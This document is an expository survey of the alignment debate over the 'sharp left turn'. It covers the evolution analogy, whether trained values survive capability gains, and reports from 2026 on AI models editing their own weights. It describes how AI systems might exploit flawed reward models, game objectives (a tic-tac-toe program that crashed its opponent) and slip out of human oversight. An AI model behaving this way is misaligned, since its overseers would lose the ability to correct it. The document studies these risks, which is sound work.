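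Soares used thought experiments to support his claim that humans are not fitness maximizers. In one, which extends his earlier point about good food, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that is better at finding safe places to live, and to correct for any loss of attractiveness to mates. A fitness maximizer would accept, but Soares would not. He also asked readers whether they would like to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as efficiently as possible, which a fitness maximizer would consider close to the best possible offer.

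In the LessWrong comments, readers suggested tests that rely less on imagination. Thomas Kwa pointed out that the average woman who wants to raise children does not donate eggs or get her male relatives to donate sperm, though either would spread her genes far more effectively. Ben Pace noted that a woman has hundreds of thousands of eggs and could pay other women to carry her children. Bensinger asked whether parents who want a big family would be tempted to keep their children poor if poorer children had more children themselves, an option a fitness maximizer would at least consider.

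Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed, saying she knew people who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She also thought a woman who hired surrogates on a huge scale would face a backlash that hurt her children too. She expanded this into a rebuttal, but later retitled it *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* after realizing that she and Soares probably meant different things by "maximizer". She included people who do the best they can with the emotions they have, even if fear keeps them from an option they know is better.

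The participants disagree about little here except the meaning of that word. According to a comment on the EA Forum copy of Soares's post, evolutionary psychologists stopped describing animals and humans as fitness maximizers in the late 1980s and began describing them as having many specialized adaptations, each of which helped with some part of survival or reproduction in the past. Yudkowsky had used the same idea in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. His example was a sense of taste that fits a world of near-starvation but now operates in a world of cheap chocolate. Cannell also accepted that many individuals do not pursue their own fitness, but he found this uninteresting.

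### Counting the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell accused Soares of criticizing one detail of evolution's design while ignoring its score. He measured the score by the number of copies of human genes that exist. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he put humans above 10,000.

Cannell also argued that in a real failure, a species would have become intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and archaeologists would now be finding the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. They have found none. One commenter replied that the lack of ruins could mean that such failures are rare, but could also mean that intelligence itself is rare, or that intelligent species usually leave biology behind, in which case humans are simply the first on Earth to get that far. Cannell noted that people would not be here to discuss the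 question if such failures had been too common. The evidence therefore comes from one species, whose outcome is not yet known.

He argued that a population can be well aligned even if almost none of its members are, because evolution produces many variations at once and in many species only a tiny fraction of animals reproduce. He therefore didn't see individuals without children as a problem for his view. He added that some people do pursue descendants deliberately, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines and men who donate sperm for little or no pay, a few of whom have committed felonies to do it. If people's other drives stopped producing enough children, the genes of people like these would spread.

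Cannell and a LessWrong user called TekhneMakre continued the argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where Cannell put his case more formally. He defined B(W) as how good a state of the world W is by the standards of human brains, and E(W) as how good it is for human genetic fitness. For about 10,000 years people have been changing the world to raise B, and E has risen enormously. He concluded that any mismatch between B and E must have had little effect.

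TekhneMakre replied that this counts a side effect as a success. People develop technology such as farming and medicine for their own reasons, because it helps with almost anything they might want. It also gives them power, and a more powerful species has more surviving children for a while. E would therefore have risen during this period whether B matched it closely or only overlapped with it early on. The same problem arises with AI, because a system with goals its developers do not share may still be very useful to them while it gains resources.

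### What natural selection selects for

TekhneMakre also thought Cannell was using the wrong measure. Natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes in the population, which is different from favoring a large population. TekhneMakre's example was a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less for each copy in existence. If p is the share of the population that carries the gene, the two groups leave offspring in these proportions:

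carriers: (1 + s)(1 − cp)

others: 1 − cp

Here s is the carriers' advantage and c is the harm to everyone. The ratio of carriers' fitness to non-carriers' fitness is always 1 + s, so the gene spreads however large c is. With s = 0.01 and c = 0.05, a population that was stable before the gene appeared will shrink by about 4 percent per generation once everyone carries it.

Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that organisms have evolved defenses against genes that spread at the expense of their hosts. TekhneMakre thought that selection between species was far too weak to have contributed much to the design of humans. On this factual question, standard practice in biology favors TekhneMakre. A commenter on Soares's original post quoted a review article in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, according to which relative fitness is almost always what matters in evolutionary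 genetics. If one genotype multiplies by 1.2 per generation and another by 1.5, both are growing, but the first has a relative fitness of 0.8 and its share of the population will shrink. However, the shares of all genotypes add up to one, so this measure cannot show whether humanity as a whole has succeeded or failed.

Sotala went further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He argued that evolution selected for particular traits and never optimized humans for fitness, which only measures how strongly those traits were selected. Suppose a climate cools and animals with thick fur leave more young, then it warms and those with thin fur do. A biologist can calculate the fitness of each type of fur, but selection produced first thick fur and then thin. On this view, one should expect minds that pursue the things selection favored, such as food,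 sex, status and the care of children, rather than fitness itself. People still pursue all of these things.

Sotala also doubted that contraception had suddenly cut the link between sex and offspring, because people had always limited how many children they raised, including by neglecting or killing infants. In an alternative title, he suggested that evolution is evidence for "robust rather than fragile generalization".

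Sotala's description of selection is more accurate than the usual shorthand, but less reassuring about AI than he thought. AI training also rewards particular behaviors. Human raters score particular answers, and no step of gradient descent measures human values as such. If people kept their specific drives and never acquired the general aim, an AI might likewise keep the specific habits that earned it good scores. Sotala thought AI training differs because developers can hold their criteria constant, while the traits that evolution favors keep changing, but this helps only if the criteria are good.

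Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) takes the broadest view of what evolution selects for. It argues that natural selection favors whatever comes into existence and lasts, and that genes are only the best-known example. People care a great deal about lasting in this sense. They want to stay alive, and they want their families, ideas and creations to outlive them. Grace therefore found humans surprisingly well aligned. But this standard is hard to fail, since almost any future contains something that lasts.

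The choice of target determines how contraception and a population of eight billion count:

| Target assigned to evolution | How the same facts count |
|---|---|
| Each person's own genetic fitness, as high as possible | Failure, because most people have far fewer children than they could |
| A gene's share of the gene pool | The size of the population is irrelevant, and people who choose small families tend to reduce their genes' share |
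| The number of copies of human genes | Success so far, because the population grew to eight billion despite contraception |
| The particular drives that selection favored | Mostly success, because people still want sex, food and children |
| The survival of patterns of any kind, including ideas | Success, as far as people preserve and spread what they value |

No discovery about people could show which row is right, because evolution has no intentions to check. Soares had already agreed in 2022 that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want anything, but he thought this did not make the situation any better. In his view, a powerful AI might likewise decide that humans were too incoherent to have clear goals, and it would not particularly care even if they did.

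A commenter on Cannell's post made a related point that matters more for AI. The history of evolution is what one would expect from a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules, but also from one that rewards copies in accurate computer simulations, or in any format that works like DNA. These targets have completely different implications for a future in which people upload their minds to computers. An AI's training record likewise fits many different goals. Unlike evolution, however, developers want something in particular, so for them there is a right answer.

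The dialogue led TekhneMakre to stop calling humans misaligned with evolution and to propose the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which strong selection for X produces a capable planner that pursues Y, where Y resembles X only under the conditions of that selection. This keeps the part of the analogy that Soares needs without giving evolution a goal. It does not fully answer Sotala, who would say that X was never fitness.

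### Separate training runs

Pope's point that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs also applies to contraception. People today learned what to value in a world that already had contraceptives. They did not first learn to value large families on the savannah and then gain access to contraceptives as adults.

This is right about individual brains, but the genes did move from one environment to the other. Genes carry the brain's built-in rewards, such as the pleasure of sex, and those rewards now lead to fewer children than they once did. The closest parallel in AI is reusing an old reward system with new training data and getting a model with different values.

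In a 2022 comment on Soares's post, Pope argued that evolution could hardly have done better. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected for brains that valued it. He compared the task to landing a plane at a particular airport without knowing where the airport is, while controlling only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. An AI, by contrast, will probably have a concept of human values while training is still shaping what it cares about.

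James Payor replied that gradient descent is just as insensitive to how a network gets its results, since it only strengthens whatever scores better locally. He also thought that our ancestors did have similar concepts, such as having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope agreed that they had related concepts, and noted that people today are more likely to value those. That supports his view that a mind can come to value only what it can represent. But it doesn't show that a mind will value the right thing among all those it can represent, and an AI will have many concepts besides human values.

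### Whether the success will last

Many of Cannell's critics granted that humans had done well by his measure so far, but they expected this to end. They argued that people might rewrite their own genes, move their minds to computers or kill everyone by accident, and that evolution has no way to stop them. Cannell called this circular because it used a prediction of doom as evidence for doom. He thought only past observations should count.

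One commenter asked Cannell to imagine a tool that reads an AI's internal states and shows that it is plotting to kill its developers. This would be strong evidence even though the developers are still alive. Cannell agreed that observed mental states are valid evidence. His rule therefore does not exclude what people say they want now, and some people, including Cannell, hope that intelligence will eventually move beyond biology. TekhneMakre took this hope as a sign of misalignment. Cannell admitted that he was somewhat misaligned if the target was literal DNA, but not completely, since he was about to have a child. He also doubted that the opinions of people his critics knew could predict much, just as opinions from 1900 could not have predicted 2023.

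Others thought natural selection would correct the problem. Suppose a tenth of couples have four children each, the rest have two, and all the children follow their parents' example. The ratio of the first group to the second then doubles every generation, going from 1:9 to 16:9 in four generations, or about a century. The first group is then 64 percent of the population. In reality this would take longer, because children often don't follow their parents' example. The critics replied that selection is still operating but may be too slow, because people could leave biology behind before selection corrects the problem.

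Cannell and one of these critics then found that they were using different standards of success. The critic guessed that the future would contain about 1 percent of what evolution could have achieved with fully aligned humans, and considered that a failure. Cannell counted anything well above zero as a success. Cannell argued that nobody would call a person with $100 billion a failure because $100 trillion might be possible. He concluded that they might disagree only about terminology.

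For AI, the choice of standard matters in practice. Cannell wanted to rebut the claim that AI will kill everyone, and 1 percent would be enough for that. Soares claimed that a future shaped by an AI with slightly wrong values would not be particularly good, because small differences in values grow when a powerful system pushes them to extremes. Alex Turner doubted this. He imagined a copy of himself that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, and didn't see why the two of them would end up badly at odds, however powerful one of them became. Some differences are clearly harmless, so Soares would need to show that the ones left by training are harmful.

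Cannell's optimism depends on his view that a sudden AI takeover is unlikely, which connects his argument to the sharp left turn. He compared the human population with a whole population of AIs, where the failures of individual systems average out. He thought the comparison would break down if the first AI to cross some threshold suddenly took over the world, which he likened to one medieval person gaining control of everything through magic. He put the chance that such a person's world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50 to 90 percent, which he acknowledged left a high risk of doom.

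## Millidge's opposite claim and Byrnes's review

Cannell expected his case for optimism to weaken if one AI suddenly became far more powerful than everything else. In May 2024 Beren Millidge gave a reason for optimism that could hold even in that case. He reversed Yudkowsky's slogan and argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because an AI learns to judge outcomes sooner and more robustly than it learns to bring them about. If he is right, an AI that suddenly becomes more capable will already know how people judge the things it can now do.

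### Judging and producing

Millidge began with a passing remark in a paper on training with human feedback. Developers using this method often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the main model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The researchers conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the main model.

Millidge thought this was true of alignment in general. He pointed out that a reward model is often tiny, sometimes a single layer on top of a language model:

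r(x) = w · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a text x internally, and w is a list of weights of the same length. If developers can get a good judge just by finding w, h(x) must already contain most of what the judge needs. Millidge attributed this to the training data. People talk about values all the time, so a model that learns to predict their writing learns their values too.

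Millidge also argued that a judge unsure about something can assume it is bad and generally do fine, while a planner has to guess correctly to get the result it wants. He added that checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that young children know what they want long before they can get it. He also thought that very few human problems come from people mistaking bad outcomes for good ones.

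In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes, who leaned towards the pessimists, gave a good example for Millidge's side. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is against anyone making one. His preference covers something far beyond his abilities, and an AI that learned it from him could still apply it after becoming able to make a plague.

The example works because anyone can recognize a super-plague as bad from its description, but actions with uncertain consequences are harder to judge. Byrnes also mentioned research on dangerous viruses. Governments often fund it, but he thinks its risk of catastrophic lab leaks is wildly out of proportion to its benefits. The officials involved presumably oppose super-plagues too. If Byrnes is right about the risk, they judge the outcome correctly but misjudge an action that could lead to it. The comparison with proofs has the same weakness,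 because a plan does not contain its consequences the way a proof contains everything needed to check it.

Millidge noted another weakness himself. If developers train a powerful model directly against a much weaker reward model, without limiting how far it can go, it may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Suppose the judge's score for an option is

J = V + ε

where V is the option's true value and ε is the judge's error. If V and ε are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, an option that scores far above average is typically only half as good as it looks. Errors like these waste part of the search. But if a few options have enormous errors, a strong search will tend to pick exactly those.

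Byrnes gives two examples in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. The images that an image classifier scores highest look like nonsense to people. He also expects that if a resourceful person were paid to get high scores from a language model judge and had years to practice, she would become very good at tricking it.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises a different objection. It argues that neural network training favors simple solutions, which helps intelligent behavior carry over to new situations much more than it helps aligned behavior, and that an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Millidge's arguments are mostly about what an AI will understand, and he admitted that he did not fully understand how to instill values in the part of an agent that acts without planning. He gives good reasons to think an AI will know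 what people want, but Soares and Yudkowsky already accepted that. The small size of reward models is also some evidence that developers can use this knowledge with few resources, but it doesn't show that the trained model will care about what people want.

### Three ingredients of progress

Byrnes thought that both slogans could be right, but about different kinds of AI. The kinds differed in whether they learned autonomously, meaning that they kept gaining lasting new knowledge, in an open-ended way, without humans supplying new training data or judging the results. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero also improved the longer it trained, without being given new data, because the rules of chess determined who had won each game.

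In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he divided this kind of progress into three ingredients:

1. Generation: something produces new variations or ideas.
2. Selection: something picks out the better ones.
3. Open-ended accumulation: new ideas build on the ones that survived, without a limit.

Natural selection does all of this with genes, and scientists do it with ideas.

Selection can rely on outside evidence or on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Evolution relies only on outside evidence. Mathematicians developed mathematics mostly by discernment, long before there were proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Byrnes emphasized that discernment improves with practice even without outside confirmation, which mattered to him because there is no proof assistant for law, military strategy or moral philosophy.

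He imagined a cynic replying that such fields have made no real progress in fifty years, and thought this was partly true. One reader brought up religion, where most people keep the beliefs they were born into, so their discernment does not seem to matter much. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would make reliable progress in moral philosophy just by thinking. It is a weaker objection in science, where evidence is available, though someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

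Byrnes accused Pope of discussing only generation, because Pope's account of the human jump was about how much knowledge people pass on. Byrnes agreed that an AI that could only generate could keep up with human knowledge, and even add a little to it if a person selected and accumulated the results. But he argued that an AI that could do all three itself could go as far beyond present knowledge as present knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt.

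This is somewhat unfair to Pope, who had discussed selection when he described models that train on their own best outputs. Byrnes himself quoted Pope saying that an AI can learn autonomously only where it is better at judging outputs than at producing them. Their real disagreement is about how far selection can go without outside evidence. Pope expected it to stall in most domains without new data. Byrnes compared evidence to fuel, and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. He argued that some scientists have always made much more progress per measurement than others, and that in his own field, neuroscience, published papers often already contain the data he needs, but nobody has analyzed them well.

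Millidge, too, relied on the gap between judging and producing. If judging is easier, an AI can learn from its own best answers, so his premise supports faster growth in capabilities as well as better alignment.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for people to draw detailed lessons from it. He preferred to compare the human genome to the code programmers write, and a person's lifetime learning to AI training. To use this comparison, he replaced evolution with a fictional designer.

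Ev is a demigod who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants each of them to pass on their genes about as well as possible, given what everyone else is doing. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of the time, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and nobody offers their life savings for the chance to pass on their genes as a sperm donor.

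Ev never managed to make people want what she wanted. This hardly mattered in her test environment, because the drives led to the right behavior anyway, but it mattered more as people gained the power to change their surroundings. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because people created the new situations themselves by generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. Their science kept working in those situations but, as in Soares's argument, nothing corrected their departures from Ev's goal.

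The story avoids two problems with the evolution analogy. Ev writes a learning algorithm and a reward system, as AI developers do, so Pope's objections to comparing evolution with training don't apply. She also has intentions, though Byrnes doesn't say exactly what they are. Cannell and Grace could reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since there are billions of people and many still want children. Byrnes answered that readers can give her any goal that would have led to the same ancient humans, and she would still be surprised. He thinks AI developers may be surprised in the same way.

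An AI could behave in ways its developers didn't expect without causing a disaster. One reader pointed out that people still avoid injury, even from cars, which Ev could not have foreseen. The reader expected training to reinforce "don't kill humans" so heavily that a very capable AI might do wild things but would not exterminate us. Whole societies have also corrected themselves, for example by turning against nicotine. The story doesn't rule out either kind of stability, but it does give developers a reason not to rely on tests in one environment if the AI will later create a very different one.

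Ev also left people alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their AIs much more closely. Byrnes thought this difference was very important and used it to reconcile the two slogans.

### Supervision and four grounds for hope

When people check an AI's work at every step, it rarely gets far ahead of what they understand, and they can say whether they like each new option it finds. In this case their preferences extend further than its abilities, as Millidge said. An AI that learns autonomously keeps creating options and concepts that nobody has considered, and its developers' earlier lessons may not carry over to them. Soares and Yudkowsky's slogan is more plausible there. Byrnes told one reader that sharp-left-turn problems, as he understood them, would disappear if developers continually realigned AIs that always had the same concepts and powers as their supervisors, but he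 considered that assumption dubious.

An optimist can hope that people will stay involved in nearly every step, as they were when using language models in January 2025. Byrnes was happy with that arrangement, but he thought it worked only because the models could not select and accumulate ideas on their own, and he expected someone to build an AI that could. He accepted that AI tools might make alignment researchers perhaps 50 percent more productive, but not ten times more, because he thought a tenfold gain would require autonomous AI, which the researchers were still trying to work out how to align.

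Another hope is that an AI could learn autonomously and remain obedient, using its creativity to refactor code or choose a factory site but not to look for new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asked how developers would keep its creativity within those bounds. He was unsure about Soares's argument that such an AI would reflect on its goals and change them, and he called this step neither fine by default nor doomed.

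Byrnes also doubted that an obedient AI would be enough. Governments fund risky virus research because they want it, so an AI that only follows their wishes won't stop it. An AI that tried to persuade them would need better judgment than theirs, but Millidge's argument assumes that an AI gets its judgment from human preferences.

Developers might also do better than Ev by using interpretability tools to try to find a concept the AI has already learned, such as human flourishing, and explicitly make it the AI's goal. One reader thought this would work better than Ev's method because concepts generalize further than simple sensations such as sweetness. Byrnes would say only that plans like this are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive an unlimited series of new ideas, including ideas about the goal itself, and he knew of no precedent for that.

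Byrnes's last option, which he called a cop-out, is to stop trying to predict the outcome. People don't know what the next generation will want, but they are generally happy to leave the future to it. Developers could likewise give AIs social and moral drives somewhat like human ones, and accept whatever those AIs come to want after learning and reflection. He thought this was possible, but that the way companies were training AI would not produce it.

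### The revision in the comments

A couple of days later, Byrnes reread his replies and decided that he had not described the optimists properly. Some expect people to stay involved, and he left his reply to that view unchanged. But people who expect language models to grow into AGI often combine two of the other hopes. They think that developers can make obedience an explicit goal, and that autonomous learning won't undermine it as long as the AI works on technical problems that people set.

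Byrnes gave three answers to this combined position. First, nobody had tested whether obedience survives autonomous learning. Second, developers would probably change their training methods before they got that far, and might then have less direct control over an AI's goals. He worried about OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for this reason, since its training relied more on rewards for correct results. Third, he wanted to know which problems people would set.

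He expected that if the AI does whatever people will pay for, competition would favor AIs that care less about obedience, because they would earn more. He saw a circular problem if the AI works on alignment. It would have to design an AI with good moral judgment, but an AI that merely obeys would not have enough judgment of its own to recognize a good design.

A reader suggested that people could ask the AI what would happen under each proposal and then judge for themselves. Byrnes replied that the AI would still have to choose which consequences to mention and which comparisons to draw, and those choices depend on values. His reply is strongest when the AI understands the subject far better than the people do. When people understand it about as well as the AI does, they can ask follow-up questions and catch a slanted answer, and Byrnes was happy for people to use AI in that way.

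### Gradual scaling and detailed values

Another reader thought that Byrnes had neglected two of the best reasons for optimism. Evolution gave people a few crude drives, but developers train language models on millions of personal stories, court judgments and books of philosophy, and some also train them on written rules of conduct. The reader concluded that AI gets a far more detailed specification of values than humans did.

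The same reader expected progress to be gradual, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed for initial training grows as the 20th power of accuracy. On that estimate, raising accuracy by 10 percent takes

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

times as much computing power. If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can find gaps in its values and fix them before the next one. The reader admitted that better algorithms could speed this up and that AIs improving themselves could ruin the argument.

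Byrnes answered that scaling is different from the sharp left turn, a term he used for the transition to open-ended autonomous learning. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with about the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and without anyone giving them new training data, whereas language models had improved because humans kept making them bigger and giving them more data. He thought the transition had not begun. He said it could happen within a single training run, but he expected it to take longer, perhaps a couple of years, and expected people to waste that time.

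He replied similarly about detailed values. Existing models had not been through the transition, so he thought their good behavior could not establish whether their values would survive it.

The reader understood this but still thought that a turn would not come without warning if progress was continuous. Both have a point, because Ord's estimate doesn't cover how much a finished model could learn by itself, but if autonomous learning arrives over a couple of years, developers will have early versions to study, and the detailed specification may help them. Soares also treats the failure of alignment as part of the turn, while Byrnes uses the term for a change that alignment could survive. Byrnes's usage has the advantage of giving people something to look for in advance, which Soares's 2022 post did not.

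### Autonomous learning in late 2026

When Byrnes wrote the review, AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. That changed in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof, which Sophie Huiberts discussed in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026), passed the proof checker Lean.

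These results show that AI can generate and select ideas well enough to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. They don't contradict Byrnes, who had written that AI could in theory keep improving at mathematics with a proof assistant checking its proofs. But they don't show that an AI can keep what it discovers and build on it for years. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

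By late 2026 researchers had made progress on parts of it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google researchers publicized on 27 October. The model holds new information in short-term memory while in use. Then, in an offline "sleep" phase, it moves that information into new long-term parameters and trains on examples it generates. It learned a series of new languages while forgetting almost nothing of the earlier ones. This is a kind of accumulation, but people set the training rules, and the method was research, not a released product.

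The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which university researchers gave a model its own weights, along with practice math problems and the correct grades. The model could edit the weights directly, test the result up to 20 times, and then submit or withdraw the change. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. In Byrnes's terms, the model generated changes and selected among them, using the grades as outside evidence, but it did not accumulate them, because every session started from the original weights.

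In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model and raised its score on a mathematics test about sixfold. Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

AI was also doing a growing share of AI research. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in September, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Byrnes would distinguish this from autonomous learning, which is what humans did with the brains they had. He compared AIs that build better AIs to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants. The two may not stay separate in practice, since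 automated researchers could discover how to make AIs learn autonomously.

### Byrnes's later views

Byrnes did not expect language models to reach that point through further scaling. In June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicted a change of method bigger than the one that produced modern language models, leading to AI that uses some of the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He gave one reason in the comments on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post from March 2026. He predicted that a model trained on text without any linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, could not solve tricky new problems in the subject, however long it spent writing notes.

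A model computes each piece of its output in a fixed number of layers, each building on the ones before. The new concepts also build on each other (understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first), and Byrnes thought there were too few layers to work through them all in turn. A human student's brain changes as she studies, but the model's weights stay the same from one piece of output to the next, so it has to make sense of the textbooks from the beginning each time.

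A commenter replied that a model can get around the limit by writing notes. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can reason in up to TL steps, because each note feeds a conclusion from the last layer back into the first. Training could also teach the model to write notes it can easily understand. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more text added to the textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model quickly enough. Nobody had run the experiment. The commenter added that AI might not need to learn this deeply to automate AI research, since the field's basic concepts already exist and models learn them in training. If so, language models could still transform AI development even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

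In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, early in 2026, the podcast host Liron asked Byrnes whether the progress of language models had surprised him. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view but supposed he would have been surprised by how much they could do. He also stopped saying they would "plateau", since chess engines keep getting better at chess without gaining other abilities. But he still thought millions of language models in a sealed box for thousands of years would not invent science and technology from nothing, the way humans did.

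Liron had become slightly more hopeful because coding agents had grown so capable while remaining friendly. Byrnes did not think this was evidence about the AI he feared. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, so they tend to act as people would. An AI working in areas no human has explored has nobody to imitate and must choose its actions by their results. His example in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* is a program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It won by asking for moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Someone who wants a machine to run a company by similar methods must first write a reward that is safe to pursue just as ruthlessly, and Byrnes says nobody knows how. He thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains also choose actions by reward and planning, and most people are not ruthless. When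 Liron pressed him for a number, he still put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent.

Byrnes also told Liron that if somebody found a way for language models to keep updating their weights with good new knowledge, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. Developers can test this prediction as methods like Google's improve. If a model learned on its own for months in an unfamiliar field and kept its character, that would be evidence against the prediction.

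## Points of agreement and the cruxes that remained

Byrnes predicted that language models would become more ruthless if they kept learning by themselves. An experiment could show this prediction to be wrong, but most of the disagreements between 2021 and 2025 are harder to test. The eight exchanges left five main cruxes, and by late 2026 there was useful evidence on three of them.

The participants fell roughly into three groups. Yudkowsky and Soares were the pessimists, and Mowshowitz and Byrnes mostly agreed with them. Pope, Cannell and Millidge were the optimists. Ngo, Shah, Christiano and Karnofsky took the danger seriously but doubted important parts of the pessimists' argument.

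### What both sides accepted

Both sides accepted from the start that an AI's abilities can extend beyond its training. In 2021 Ngo was not surprised that a language model could handle texts ten times longer than those it was trained on, and Shah could accept Yudkowsky's story of a game-playing system that comes to understand people. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists a version of this claim among the points the team agreed on most. Pope was more reserved because he expected abilities to extend only about as far as the data did.

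Karnofsky and Soares also began by agreeing that training which mainly rewards results favors instrumental subgoals. Soares called this part of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* "broadly right". Ngo had expected most of the danger to come from similar training, and the DeepMind team wanted to expand its work on process-based feedback, which judges how a model does a task as well as how the task turns out. Pope and Millidge based their optimism on what models learn from human data, so this agreement is less relevant to their arguments. The agreement matters more now than it did in 2022 because laboratories have greatly expanded training on outcomes, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues noted in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

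People also disagreed less about takeoff speed than the word "sharp" suggests. In a footnote to his summary, Karnofsky guessed that takeoff would be explosively fast by any normal standard, though not quite as "overnight" as Soares and Yudkowsky pictured it. One DeepMind respondent expected AI development and the wider world to "get very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level. Pope described two ways a fast takeoff could happen, and Byrnes expected his version of the turn to take perhaps a couple of years. They mainly disagreed about whether people would have time to notice and correct a failure.

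Some participants changed their claims about evolution. Mowshowitz conceded that if the human jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms directly. TekhneMakre stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution. Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to the details of AI training, but he had already argued against the analogy in a 2021 post. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he still thought it fine to cite evolution as an existence proof, an example showing that something can happen. Most participants could accept this limited use. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to draw more from the analogy, and neither withdrew it in these exchanges.

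The two sides also agreed, without noticing, that an AI would understand what people want. Millidge argued for this, and Yudkowsky had told Barnett that he doubted only that AIs would adopt human values.

The exchanges changed people's overall estimates of the danger only slightly. Ngo's estimate moved mostly because of arguments about politics. Karnofsky learned of a problem he hadn't considered, but he had expected to meet an argument of about that strength eventually, so he was not sure his estimate had changed at all.

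### Five disagreements that survived

The table shows where the main participants stood on each crux. Some of them held their positions only tentatively.

| Question | More pessimistic answer | More optimistic answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will capability gains be sudden or steady? | Sudden: Yudkowsky, Soares | Steady, though possibly fast: Christiano, Shulman, Shah, Pope | Forecasts made before each new model, which either keep holding or fail badly without a matching jump in computing power or research effort |
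| Does valuable research need dangerous goal pursuit? | Yes: Yudkowsky, Soares | Not necessarily: Ngo, Karnofsky | An AI that leads original conceptual research for a long time without seeking power or revising its goals |
| Do trained values persist when an AI gains new options? | Probably not: Yudkowsky, Soares, Byrnes | Yes: Millidge, Pope. Yes, if the AI is truly aligned beforehand: Christiano | Tests of the same AI before and after it has learned by itself for months in an unfamiliar field |
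| Can developers test their methods on weaker systems? | Not for the problems that matter most: Yudkowsky, Soares | To a large extent: Christiano, Shah | A record of whether failures in strong models appeared earlier in weak ones, and whether the fixes still worked |
| Will humans stay in the loop? | Not once AI can learn autonomously: Byrnes | Yes: many optimists, by Byrnes's account | The share of AI work that people still check and understand as AI does more of it |

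The answers to these questions affect one another. If people check each new idea an AI has, the AI never has to go far guided only by its values. Steady gains in capability would also make tests on weaker systems more informative, because each model would differ only a little from the next. Someone who expects a sudden leap therefore has a reason to be pessimistic about the other questions too.

Experiments on models cannot settle whether people will keep overseeing AIs, because that depends partly on what companies choose. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that runs a company. It would be useless unless it kept figuring out new things in new domains, and nobody can predict what those things will be. The more closely people check what it learns, the less they gain from it. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's own research is an early case of this pressure to check less, although people still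 supervise the work.

Karnofsky's proposed test for automated alignment research has not produced a clear result either. There is better evidence on the speed of progress, the persistence of values and the usefulness of weaker systems.

### Steady progress can still be fast

The main argument for expecting steady gains is that progress has been steady so far. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been "extremely smooth". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, concludes that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. Yudkowsky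 still fears there will not be enough time for this.

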